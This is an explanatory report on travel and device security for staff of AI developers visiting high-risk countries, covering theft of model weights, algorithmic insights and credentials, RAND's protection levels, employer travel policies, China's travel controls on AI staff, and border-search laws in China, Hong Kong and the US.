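# Travel and device security for AI staff visiting high-risk countries

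## What travelling AI staff carry and who might want it

Travel security covers an organisation's staff, and the devices and accounts they use, while they are away from its premises. It matters particularly to companies that develop advanced AI, because their staff often go abroad to attend conferences and visit partners and family, and some of the governments along the way may want what those staff know or can access. Each trip involves a sequence of decisions: whether to go at all, which laptop to bring, what to say to a border officer, where to leave the laptop during dinner, how to handle a stranger who asks unusually good questions, and what to do with the laptop back home.

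The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai is an ordinary trip for a researcher at an American AI developer. According to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), the July 2026 conference drew 1,568 experts, 432 of them foreign guest speakers. The Shanghai government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026) reports that the academic meeting held alongside it attracted researchers from the United States, Japan, Singapore and France.

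The researcher's laptop holds slides, notes, a copy of a code repository and a few months of chat history. The laptop and phone are both logged in to company systems, perhaps including the ones that run the models. The researcher has also spent two years working on an unpublished training method and takes that knowledge to Shanghai.

### Weights, insights and credentials

Travelling staff should not carry model weights, the most expensive thing the company owns. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Sella Nevo, who led a study of weight theft at the US research organisation RAND, explained why thieves want them in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Estimates at the time put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200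 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Those models are now long out of date, but a thief who steals weights still avoids the cost of training and the developer's monitoring, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

The size of model weights helps defenders. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put frontier models in the range of terabytes. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to move over a 100-megabit connection, long enough for an alert security team to notice. Size also makes it practical to keep the weights in a few guarded places. RAND's five levels of protection require, from the second level upward, that weights be stored "exclusively on servers, not on local devices, such as laptops". If a developer follows this rule, a customs officer who copies an employee's hard drive does not get the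 weights from that alone.

No such rule could work for algorithmic insights. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines these as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. A bespoke training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much to pass on in conversation. Other insights fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, and the study found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Its example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is compact enough that it could leak through an overheard phone call.

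Stealing better methods can reduce the computing power a rival needs. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, per year. A rival one year behind in methods therefore needs nearly three times the computing power for the same result. Stolen weights are useful at once, whereas a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though it then improves every model that person trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some insights confer an advantage for only weeks and others for years, so two researchers on the same flight may carry very different risks.

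Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accuse China-based AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. This is good evidence that rivals want frontier capabilities, but weaker evidence that travellers are in danger, since a company that can learn enough by querying a model from its own offices has less reason to target travelling staff. However, distillation only produces an imitation, so anyone who wants the original weights or unpublished training methods still has to get them from the developer.

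Travelling staff also carry credentials, which are the passwords, security keys and logged-in sessions that give access to company systems. For many travellers, these are probably worth more than all the files on the laptop. When a user logs in, the server issues a session token, a small file that the browser or app sends with each later request so the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies the token may be able to act as that user from another connection, without a password or second factor, until the token expires or the company cancels it.

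RAND's second level of protection makes this attack less effective against the weights themselves. Staff must confirm their identity with a hardware security key for each sensitive action, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds. They can still do this work outside the office over an encrypted link to the company network, so a researcher in Shanghai could have access to the weights without carrying a copy. The third level restricts this access by requiring users to go through software that makes copying difficult.

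Attackers target logins in the AI field. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, describes a China-aligned group that impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts. Because the targets worked on policy, the case is weak evidence about attempts on engineers with access to models.

### Attackers and levels of protection

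Recent reporting suggests that the interest is broad. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, which found that foreign spies are targeting leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively. The investigation named China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports a US intelligence warning that China is mobilising government, private firms and citizens to obtain AI and semiconductor technology, using methods that include hacking and honey traps. AI companies seem to take the threat seriously. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that labs have been recruiting from the intelligence services. None of these reports gives a rate of targeting, and no public source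 shows how many of the 432 foreign speakers in Shanghai had a laptop copied.

RAND's way around the missing numbers is to classify attacks by the resources behind them. It calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5.

| Class | Resources behind one operation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
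| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicate, industrial spies, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | Intelligence agency on a standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state powers | Most capable states on a top-priority operation |

Weight security levels run from WSL1 to WSL5 and insight security levels from ISL1 to ISL5, numbered to match the OC levels of attacks. A system at level 3, for example, should probably stop an OC3 attack. For level 5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the system stops most OC5 operations. Each insight level adds measures to a suitable weight level. A company that thinks its weights are the more likely target may reasonably choose WSL4 for them and stay at ISL2, which is mostly good ordinary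 practice, for its insights. ISL4 and ISL5 restrict travel itself, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether that kind of protection is worthwhile.

These scales classify individual operations, not the countries that run them. A state that can mount an OC5 operation mounts only a handful of them, while the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A researcher at a conference is therefore much more likely to face an OC4 operation, or a cheaper one, than an OC5 operation.

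Staff are also easier to target abroad. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that has to work secretly and from a distance, and it warns that organisations face a much harder task where intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A traveller is in that situation even on a week-long visit. The local service already has people, legal cover and access to the phone network, so targeting one more person takes little extra effort.

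### The laptop outside the office

Both RAND studies list "physical access to devices in other locations" as a separate attack. If the office is well guarded, an attacker can instead break into an employee's home, take a laptop in a public place, or talk their way into a hotel room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that countries often access devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection, and that capable attackers have the infrastructure to reach devices left in hotel rooms. They consider the problem worse for insights than for weights, because researchers carry research code and documentation on their laptops.

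Few public cases support this, and RAND cites two. US border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory returning from Chile, and pressured him into letting them search his NASA-issued phone. News outlets also reported a belief that someone had copied the laptop of Carlos Gutierrez, then US commerce secretary, during a visit to China in late 2007. The first case was a border search by the traveller's own government, and the second is only a suspicion. RAND argues that most state operations never become public, as several national security experts told its researchers. This is plausible but hard to check.

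Full-disk encryption is the standard protection for a device in someone else's hands. It scrambles everything in storage so that nobody can read it without the key, but how well it works depends heavily on the state of the device. When the owner starts a laptop and enters the password, the laptop unlocks the key and keeps a copy in its working memory, because it needs the key to open every file. The key stays there when the owner locks the screen or closes the lid, which puts most laptops to sleep. An attacker with the right tools can then try to extract it. In a cold boot attack, for instance, the attacker chills the memory chips so that their contents fade slowly, restarts the machine with special software, and reads out the key. If the owner switches the laptop off fully, the memory fades within seconds or minutes, and the attacker then has to guess the password to unscramble the data.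 A phone has similar protection after a restart, until someone enters the passcode for the first time.

A device that is switched off is safer than one that is on but locked, but RAND warns that even encrypted devices that are switched off are sometimes vulnerable. An attacker can copy the encrypted drive, film the owner typing the password with a camera hidden in the hotel room, and later use the password to decrypt the copy. Or the attacker can plant something, such as a device that records keystrokes, and wait for the owner to come back and log in. Security specialists call this an "evil maid" or unattended-device attack. The equipment can be cheap. RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, with a hidden chip that gives remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

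Employers add a second layer with managed devices, which they configure, monitor and can wipe remotely. At ISL2, every phone, laptop and tablet that reaches systems holding insights must be managed, so that the company can enforce encryption, screen locks and software updates. Remote wiping only works if the device goes online, and whoever has seized a laptop can keep it offline. The company can still cancel the laptop's session tokens, because it does that on its own servers.

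### What makes a country high-risk

An employer calls a country high-risk when it judges that the state there is both able and likely to target the employer's staff, devices or data. Government travel advisories are only a partial guide because they mostly rate dangers to the person, such as crime, unrest or arbitrary detention. A laptop can be at risk even in a city where travellers are physically safe.

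The judgement differs between companies. A company that publishes its model weights has no weights to lose when its staff travel, though it may have unpublished methods. A Chinese developer sending staff to San Francisco has much the same reasons for caution as an American one sending staff to China. The Bikkannavar search happened at the US border. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recount how participants in a scientific conference in Houston received the proceedings in the mail on discs that carried malware from the Equation Group, a hacking operation that security researchers widely link to the NSA.

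A traveller's nationality and family also affect the risk. RAND notes that attackers can pressure a target through friends and relatives, and cites reports of China intimidating and coercing exiles around the world. A researcher whose parents live in Shanghai therefore faces a different risk from a colleague with the same job and laptop.

### Four routes to loss

Travel can expose an employer's data and accounts in four main ways, and what is exposed differs between them. Two of these are border searches and unattended devices. In a border search, officers have both the device and its owner, and may demand the password. Once the owner has entered it, encryption does little to protect whatever is on the device or logged in from it. When a device is left unattended, an attacker may get hold of it without the owner there to unlock it. Encryption and a full shutdown then help protect the data,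 and signs of tampering can show that someone has interfered with the device.

A hostile network is one that an attacker runs or can monitor. It may be a fake Wi-Fi access point with the hotel's name, or the national phone network, since RAND includes intercepting communications among the state powers it attributes to OC4. Encryption hides the content of most traffic, so the attacker has a better chance of stealing credentials by luring the user to a false login page or exploiting a flaw in the device.

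People can be pressed for information without anyone touching their devices, through anything from friendly questions after a talk to bribery, seduction and threats. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked such human approaches as their highest concern. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave the example of a company where 50 employees can read the full model weights and the company is 98% sure of each employee. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%. This calculation assumes unrestricted access, which a company can end by changing its systems, but it has no comparable way to remove a training method from a researcher's memory before a trip. Even a loyal researcher may give the method away, because, as RAND points out, a recruiter can pose as anyone and use whatever story fits the target's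 beliefs. The researcher may think they are helping an academic colleague.

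## Deciding who may travel, where and on what terms

The security risk of a trip depends largely on who goes and what they can access while away, and an employer can decide both before anyone books a flight. A workable approval procedure rates the destination, the traveller's access and the purpose of the trip. The approver then chooses one of four outcomes: normal travel, loaner devices only, travel with access suspended, or refusal. A loaner device is a laptop or phone that the employer issues for one trip, loads with only what the traveller needs, and wipes or destroys afterwards.

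### Rating the trip

The easiest way to rate a destination is to adopt an existing list. MIT's *Secure Travel Recommendations* rates countries "Extreme", "High" or "Medium" based on warnings from the US State Department, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the World Health Organization. Such a list takes little work to maintain and is hard to dispute but, like the advisories behind it, mostly rates dangers to travelers themselves.

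An AI company therefore also needs its own list. Connor Group, a US consulting firm, has published one that bars its staff from using company equipment or doing client work in 15 places, including China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The list also includes Taiwan, which it wrongly labels a special administrative region. An AI company that copied the list would apply the same rule to Taipei, a routine stop for people who work with chips, as to Pyongyang. A short list is easy to apply, but someone has to check each entry against the company's own reasons for restricting travel.

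The approver should give the trip the highest rating of any stop on the itinerary. A flight from San Francisco to Singapore with a change in Hong Kong counts as a trip to Hong Kong, where police can in some circumstances demand device passwords. A direct flight is often the cheapest security measure. Trips to some destinations also need permission from outside the company. Stanford University's *Plan ahead to protect your data while traveling abroad* tells staff that travel to certain countries, or activity there, may require authorisation from the US government.

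To rate the traveller's access, the approver needs to know what the person's accounts can reach, what the person could explain from memory, and what colleagues would do on the person's word alone. Job titles are a poor guide to this. A junior engineer who maintains the servers may be able to reach the model weights, while a famous scientist at the same company may not have logged in to those servers for a year.

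The purpose of the trip matters because it determines what the company gains and how visible the traveller is. A conference programme lists a speaker's name, subject and dates months ahead, which gives others time to arrange a meeting with the speaker or a search of their hotel room. The approver should also ask who issued the invitation, who is paying, and whether a colleague with less access could go instead.

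The purpose on the company's form should match the one on the visa application. Under border rules that China introduced in September 2026, foreigners who give false information in a visa application can be banned from entering for one to five years, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). An employee who describes a partner meeting as a holiday to avoid the company's questions risks such a ban if the visa application says the same.

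### What each outcome protects

Employees normally travel with their managed laptop and stay logged in. Under a loaner-only rule, they leave that laptop at home, which protects the old files, notes and chat history on it. But if they sign in from the loaner with their usual account and permissions, an attacker who controls the loaner can reach whatever the managed laptop could reach.

The company closes that gap by suspending the account's access to sensitive systems before departure and restoring it after the traveller returns. It has to make the change on its own servers, and the suspension must apply wherever the account connects from. Blocking logins from China would not be enough, because someone who copies a session token in Shanghai can use it through a server in California. A traveller with suspended access cannot let an attacker in, even under threat, as long as colleagues at home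 refuse to restore access on the basis of a phone call.

Device and access restrictions don't protect what the traveller knows. A researcher with a loaner device and no permissions can still explain a training method over dinner, so refusing the trip is the only one of the four outcomes that keeps an algorithmic insight out of the country entirely. An employer that ranks the outcomes only by severity can miss this and believe that suspending a researcher's access has dealt with the main risk.

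The table applies the procedure to four employees of an American developer. In the table, suspended access also means that employees take loaner devices on work trips and no company devices on private trips.

| Traveller | Main exposure | Conference in Toronto | Conference in Shanghai | Family visit to Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Staff and candidate records, email | Normal travel | Loaner devices only | Access suspended |
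| Engineer with weight access | Login that reaches the weights | Normal travel | Access suspended | Access suspended |
| Researcher with unpublished methods | Memory, code and notes | Normal travel, after a review of the talk | Refusal if the methods will stay valuable for years; otherwise access suspended | Access suspended, with a briefing |
| Executive | Company plans, broad knowledge, authority over staff | Loaner devices only | Access suspended, with a deputy holding the authority | Access suspended, with a deputy holding the authority |

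Recruiters are a greater security risk than they appear, because their files show who works on what, how much they earn and who has been thinking of leaving. A foreign intelligence service could use those files to choose people to approach as sources. A recruiter visiting Shanghai should carry a loaner device that holds only the records of the candidates for that trip.

The engineer is the easiest case. Nearly all the exposure comes from one set of permissions, which an administrator can switch off in minutes. The engineer can then give the talk and meet the partners more or less as planned.

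The researcher is the hardest case, and the table lists different decisions for a conference and a family visit in the same city. People at a conference are expected to discuss their research with strangers, and the company can send another speaker, but nobody else can visit the researcher's parents in their place. The decision also depends on how long the method will stay valuable. If it will be public in six weeks, refusing the trip protects very little.

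Executives are a risk when they travel partly because staff tend to do what they ask. An attacker who controls an executive's email account can ask a subordinate to send a document or approve a login, and the subordinate may well comply. If the executive hands authority over such requests to a deputy for the trip and tells staff, they no longer have a reason to act on emails from the executive's account that make them.

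### Travel rules at RAND's upper levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include travel rules in the top two of their five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. At ISL4, which is meant to stop most standard operations by leading intelligence services, an employer restricts international travel by staff with access to insights and requires them to seek approval in advance, especially for high-risk destinations. Staff may connect to systems containing insights only from a few approved, fixed office locations that meet standards for physical security, connectivity and monitoring. They may not connect while travelling or from a hot desk in a shared office, even through a VPN (an encrypted link to the company network). The employer also includes trips to high-risk places in a surveillance programme that looks for unusual behaviour among staff.

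ISL5 goes further by restricting travel for people with access to the most sensitive insights, particularly to places or events where the employer sees a high risk of targeting or recruitment. Such trips need a security review and senior approval, and the employer may ban them completely for certain roles or destinations. Because the rule covers events, it can also apply to a conference in a friendly country. The employer also bans all remote work on insights and may require staff to live on or beside the site.

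These lists describe what a given level of protection would probably require, but RAND does not recommend that every developer adopt them. Its experts disagreed about whether the measures were good value for money, though few disputed the need for strong measures or their cost. Of the 20 participants in RAND's workshop, only one had expertise in AI research, while eight worked in security engineering or security leadership. The panel was therefore better placed to judge which measures would stop spies than how researchers would respond to losing their conferences.

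A company can still adopt single measures from ISL4 without taking on the whole level. Suspending an engineer's access for a week in Shanghai amounts to applying the ISL4 rule on remote access to one trip. This would not protect the company's insights to ISL4, but it costs far less and covers the days when the traveller is within easy reach of a foreign intelligence service.

### What employers do

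OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish travel rules for their staff, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether an engineer with weight access at one of these companies may take a work laptop to Shanghai. There are reasonable grounds for keeping such rules private, since attackers can learn from published rules which travellers carry live logins, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules exist.

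Public information about AI companies mostly concerns matters related to travel approval, such as staff screening and legal help at the border. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had begun to screen employees and job candidates more strictly because of concerns about China, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools*. EMARKETER's *Immigration policy enters the workplace* describes an OpenAI programme for staff whom US immigration officers detain or subject to long border inspections. It offers them quick access to immigration lawyers and up to $15,000 for legal fees, travel, meals and lodging. OpenAI thus treats the US border as a risk to its staff, but the programme helps them only after a problem occurs and does not decide who should travel.

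BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, sent a memo telling staff going to China on business to take temporary loaner phones, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DealStreetAsia's *BlackRock bars employees from using company devices for China travel*. Staff could not take company iPhones, iPads or laptops, or connect remotely by VPN. Those on personal trips to China could not access the BlackRock network at all. Reuters could not verify the memo, but a source told the agency that the policy was not new. These rules apply to BlackRock's staff in general, most of whom know nothing comparable to a training method for a frontier model.

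Universities publish their rules more freely. The University of Nevada, Reno's *International travel laptop program* makes loaner laptops and tablets mandatory for China, Iran, Russia and other high-risk countries, and voluntary almost everywhere else. The University of Nebraska's *International Travel Guidance and Best Practices* advises staff travelling to China to request a loaner, carry only essential data and read their email online instead of storing it on the machine. Universities sort travellers mainly by destination, which keeps the programme simple but means a historian and a chip designer going to the same country get the same laptop. An AI company has fewer people, with far more to lose, so it has good reason to sort them by what they can access as well.

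Two online polls by the research firm Gartner give a rough idea of ordinary corporate practice. In *What controls do you have for employees traveling to China?*, 37% of 117 participants said they used loaner laptops and wiped them on return, and 53% said they blocked access to critical systems. In *What security measures do you have in place*, which covered high-risk countries in general, only 7% of 243 participants chose loaner laptops and 1% chose burner phones.

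The two results conflict less than they seem to. The shares in the China poll add up to 184%, so participants could evidently choose several answers. In the poll on high-risk countries, the shares add up to 100%, which suggests that each participant chose only one answer, and 41% chose multi-factor authentication. The 7% who chose loaner devices therefore probably considered them their main measure, and others may use them too. Both polls are undated and their participants were self-selected, but they suggest that companies block access more often than they issue loaners, perhaps because blocking access requires no spare hardware.

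### China's controls on its own AI staff

The strictest known travel policy for AI staff is the Chinese government's, which began as advice. In early 2025 officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States but did not formally ban travel, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials feared that travellers might reveal technical information or that the US might detain them as leverage in negotiations. American employers have much the same worries about China.

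DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, began collecting its staff's passports in March, soon after it released its R1 model, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The article gives the year as 2026, but R1 came out in January 2025, so the collection almost certainly began in 2025. The stated reason was that staff might have access to state or commercial secrets. Employers sometimes presented the arrangement as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, and no court reviewed it.

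*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that, by May 2026, Chinese government agencies had begun to require approval before foreign travel from people in advanced AI work whom they considered strategically important, including staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that Beijing had long held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies. The focus on AI and the inclusion of private firms were new. The rules covered founders and executives as well as researchers, but nobody outside the government seemed to know whether officials selected people by seniority or by role.

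A national regulation followed on 15 September 2026. ABC News reports that Chinese citizens who break the rules on exporting or importing technology can now be banned from leaving the country if the breach endangers industrial or technological security. Those who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return. *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, carries the National Immigration Administration's assurance that ordinary travel is not restricted. The regulation punishes violations, so on its face it does not require engineers who have broken no rules to get permission for a holiday. The approval requirement for AI staff comes from separate, mostly unpublished instructions.

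Two weeks later the instructions also covered families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need government approval even for short trips abroad. This is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of everyone under restriction. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) adds, from the same reporting, that Beijing plans to widen the list of people over time. Almost everything known about the approval system comes from anonymous sources who spoke to a few news organisations. The trend towards tighter controls is well supported, because reports from 2025 and 2026 are consistent, but the number of people affected is unknown.

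These controls resemble RAND's ISL5, which also involves senior approval and outright refusals, but the state makes the decisions instead of the employer. A researcher who dislikes an American company's travel rules can resign, whereas a Chinese researcher whom the state considers strategic probably cannot escape the rule by changing jobs. RAND's levels also put no travel limits on relatives. Requiring approval for spouses and children makes it harder for a whole family to emigrate during a holiday, which suggests that Beijing is trying to prevent departures as well as leaks.

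It is hard to tell whether the controls work, because no one can observe the leaks they prevent. The Next Web points out that they become harder to enforce as the affected group grows from a handful of DeepSeek staff to several thousand researchers. They may also push people out. According to Bloomberg's reporting in InternetUA, ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Recruits at an employer that copied the policy would face the same choice, and the employer would have less power to make them stay. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

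### Private trips and family visits

Few employers in democracies claim a right to forbid a holiday, and most published policies restrict company property instead. University of Arkansas guidance from 2023 does not require staff to register private trips to China, but it restricts their use of university devices, systems and data there. BlackRock cuts off network access. These rules do not cover the traveller's own phone, which may hold work messages and a logged-in email account. Arkansas advises against taking personal technology to China, but the University of Nevada, Reno does not lend equipment for personal travel, so a careful employee there who visits family in China would have to buy a spare device. Connor Group tells staff to update their devices and delete files before personal trips.

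An AI company would do better to lend staff a clean phone for personal trips. They will probably go anyway, and travelling privately gives them little protection from a state that is interested in them. In July 2025, the State Department said that China had stopped a US patent office employee from leaving the country during a personal visit (Free Malaysia Today, *BlackRock imposes restriction on use of company devices for China travel*, 2025).

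Whether an employer should refuse family visits or allow them on strict terms depends partly on how many staff would go secretly if refused. Suppose a visit with company devices and live logins carries a risk of 1, and suspending access and leaving company devices at home cuts that to 0.2. If the employer allows visits on those terms and everyone complies, the average risk is 0.2. If the employer refuses, some staff will go anyway, tell nobody and take their devices, and the average risk equals the share who do so. Refusal is therefore safer only if fewer than one in five would go secretly.

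For a researcher who mostly carries sensitive information in memory, the same precautions might cut the risk only to 0.8, so refusing the trip would protect the company better unless more than four in five such researchers travelled anyway. These numbers are invented, and a real employer would have to guess them. But the comparison explains why refusal can make sense for protecting what a researcher knows and is usually a mistake for protecting logins. It leaves out the effect on the researcher, who may not get to see an ill parent, and on their likelihood of staying with the company.

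### Fairness

A travel rule that applies to all staff can still affect mainly a few of them. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 staff have close family in China and visit once a year, and one in 20 of the other 900 also goes each year. The 10% of staff with family there then make 100 of the company's 145 annual trips, or 69%. They fill in most of the forms, lose access most often and, at ISL4, account for most of the entries in the surveillance programme. Staff with family in China will look suspicious to an analyst who reads these entries without allowing for family visits.

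Foreign intelligence services put pressure on people through their relatives, so there is a real security argument for considering employees' family ties and nationality. Under RAND's ISL4, staff with access to top-sensitivity insights disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion. At ISL5, employers limit certain insights to people within a single national clearance system and do not routinely share them with foreign nationals on staff. These rules protect the company by treating a colleague's family or nationality as a security risk.

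A nationality rule can ignore people's roles and records, as a recent US government order did. The order, issued on 12 June 2026, suspended access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, as Trivium China's *US bans access to Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. The White House had lifted it by 1 July, according to Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026).

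Rating trips by the traveller's access and destination, and not by birthplace, avoids the worst of this. An engineer from Ohio and an engineer from Hangzhou who both have access to the model weights would both lose it during a week in China. Family ties are then a reason to offer help, in the form of a briefing before the visit, a loaner device for private use, and a named person to call if someone questions the traveller or a relative. The company should also promise that suspended access will not count against anyone in a performance review, because otherwise the policy would harm the careers of the staff who visit home most often.

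Employers sometimes create these family ties by relocating staff. In 2024 Microsoft offered jobs in other countries to between 700 and 800 of its cloud and AI staff in China, according to GZERO Media's *Is it time for US AI companies to leave China?*. Anyone who accepted left a high-risk posting but gained a reason to visit family in China every year.

### Alternatives to travelling

The company can sometimes get what it wants from a trip without sending anyone. A speaker can show the same slides to the same audience remotely and keep their laptop at home. This also removes the informal conversations between sessions, which account for most of the reason to attend and most of the risk. The slides still need a review because a careless slide can reveal an unpublished method.

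Moving a meeting to a third country, such as Singapore, removes the host state's control over border checks, hotels and the phone network. It does little to prevent in-person approaches, because a recruiter posing as an academic can travel there too. The move suits an engineer with access to model weights better than a researcher who knows a method worth stealing, although the engineer could also go to the original venue with that access suspended.

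When a company hosts a meeting, the visitors take on the travel risk instead of its staff. Focal News' *Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Beijing-based AI safety group met OpenAI employees in San Francisco to discuss China's approach to safety and possible international efforts to slow advanced AI development. None of the OpenAI staff had to cross a border. The hosts need a meeting room well away from research areas and a guest network with no route to company systems, which most large offices already have.

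China's own travel controls limit how many meetings can be held outside the country. Senior staff at Alibaba or DeepSeek, the people an American researcher would most like to meet, now need official approval to leave. A meeting abroad may therefore be impossible, leaving a video call, which either government might monitor, or a trip to China.

### How travel policies fail

An otherwise sound travel policy often fails because requests arrive too late. If an employee asks on Thursday to fly on Saturday and a loaner takes a week to prepare, the approver has to choose between wasting the ticket and approving the trip with the employee's normal laptop. A better default for late requests is to suspend the employee's access and send them without a company laptop, which an administrator can arrange in minutes. Preparing loaners faster also helps. Google has described self-service stations in most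 of its offices where 30,000 staff borrowed Chromebooks more than 100,000 times. It built them for convenience rather than high-risk travel, but they show that borrowing a laptop need not take a week.

Unreported private trips are harder to prevent. A company may notice a login from Chengdu, but not a trip on which an employee carries an unpublished method and never logs in. China addresses this by holding passports, which few employers elsewhere could or should do. Those employers depend on staff to report their trips, and staff will do so if the form takes two minutes and the company nearly always approves travel on terms they already know. Refusing a family visit encourages other staff not to report their own.

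Executives tend to get exceptions because the people who run the policy work for them. An executive who wants to take their normal phone to Shanghai can usually get a junior administrator to agree, even though the executive's accounts and knowledge are among the most useful to an attacker. RAND cites a case involving a US commerce secretary in which a laptop was suspected of having been copied in China. China's controls have faults, but they apply to founders and executives too. A company can partly achieve this by giving the final decision on executive travel to a board member or security chief whom the traveller cannot overrule, and by recording every exception with the name of the person who granted it.

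## What border officers can demand

Border officers may ask for a traveller's phone and its passcode, regardless of company travel rules. The consequences of refusing depend on the country. Refusing can be a crime in Hong Kong. It is not a crime in the United States, but officers there may turn away a foreign visitor who refuses. In mainland China, the state security articles on device inspections do not mention passwords, but officers have other ways to get the data.

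| | Mainland China (state security) | Hong Kong | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Counter-Espionage Law and procedures of 2024 | National Security Law and rules of March 2026 | Border exception to the Fourth Amendment and a directive of January 2026 |
| Trigger | Counter-espionage work | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the device holds evidence of a national security offence | None for a search by hand; reasonable suspicion or a national security concern for a search with copying equipment |
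| Who approves | A state security chief at city level or above | Normally a magistrate, otherwise a senior police officer | Nobody for a search by hand; a supervisor for a search with copying equipment |
| Refusing to unlock | No specific penalty, but possible sanctions for obstruction | Up to one year in prison and a HK$100,000 fine | No criminal penalty, but possible loss of the device and, for foreigners, refusal of entry |
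| Keeping and copying | Officers can seize the device or extract its data | Police can seize, decrypt and copy | Officers can hold the device, normally for up to five days, and copy it in some cases |

### Mainland China

China's civilian intelligence and counter-espionage agency, the Ministry of State Security, issued two sets of procedures on 26 April 2024 that took effect on 1 July. The Provisions on Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures for State Security Organs (the State Council's English title) cover device inspections outside criminal cases, and the other set covers criminal investigations. CISTEC (2024), a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, translated the relevant articles of both.

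Officers could already inspect devices under Article 25 of the Counter-Espionage Law, and the procedures set out how they must do it. Under Article 40 of the procedures, officers need approval from the head of a state security organ at city level or above, and they must draw up an inspection notice. In an emergency, they can inspect a device on the spot without a notice if they show an identity card, but they still need that official's approval.

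The legal scholar Lu Chenyuan argues in Radio Free Asia's *New rules let China's state security police check people's devices* (2024) that officers can search devices without a warrant or an open criminal case. This is correct, because the security service, not a court, approves the search. In an emergency, officers also don't have to show the traveller a notice, so the traveller cannot tell whether anyone approved the search.

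Article 41 applies to whoever owns, holds or looks after a device, so an employee cannot avoid an inspection by saying that the laptop belongs to the company. Either that person or a witness must be present, so officers can search the laptop in front of a witness while its user sits in another room. If officers cannot inspect the device on the spot, they can have the traveller bring it to another location, or they can take it there themselves with the traveller's consent and a written list of what they took.

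The definition of electronic data in Article 80 of the criminal procedures covers most of what is on a work laptop. It includes emails, chat messages, documents, photographs, login records, authentication details, digital certificates and programs, so it covers an AI developer's code and an engineer's credentials. When officers inspect items they suspect are linked to activity endangering national security, Article 55 requires them to seize the original storage if they can. Otherwise they extract the data on site or over a network.

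Articles 40 to 45, which govern device inspections, do not require anyone to reveal a password and set no penalty for withholding one. Refusing is still risky. Under Article 107, a person who is warned for deliberately obstructing officers, or for refusing help that the law requires, can face an administrative penalty on the spot. Officers can also seal and keep a device if they find signs of an offence and want to look further.

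In May 2024 the ministry said it was absurd to think that everyone entering China would have their phone checked. Its statement, which CISTEC also translated, says inspections concern people and organisations connected with counter-espionage work, such as someone suspected of photographing a restricted military zone, and not ordinary arrivals. The ministry added that officers need approval even in an emergency, whereas the general Chinese rule lets them act first and seek approval later. Article 40 supports this. But the procedures let officers judge who is connected with counter-espionage work, and an American engineer who spends a week asking Chinese researchers about their methods could fit that description more easily than a tourist.

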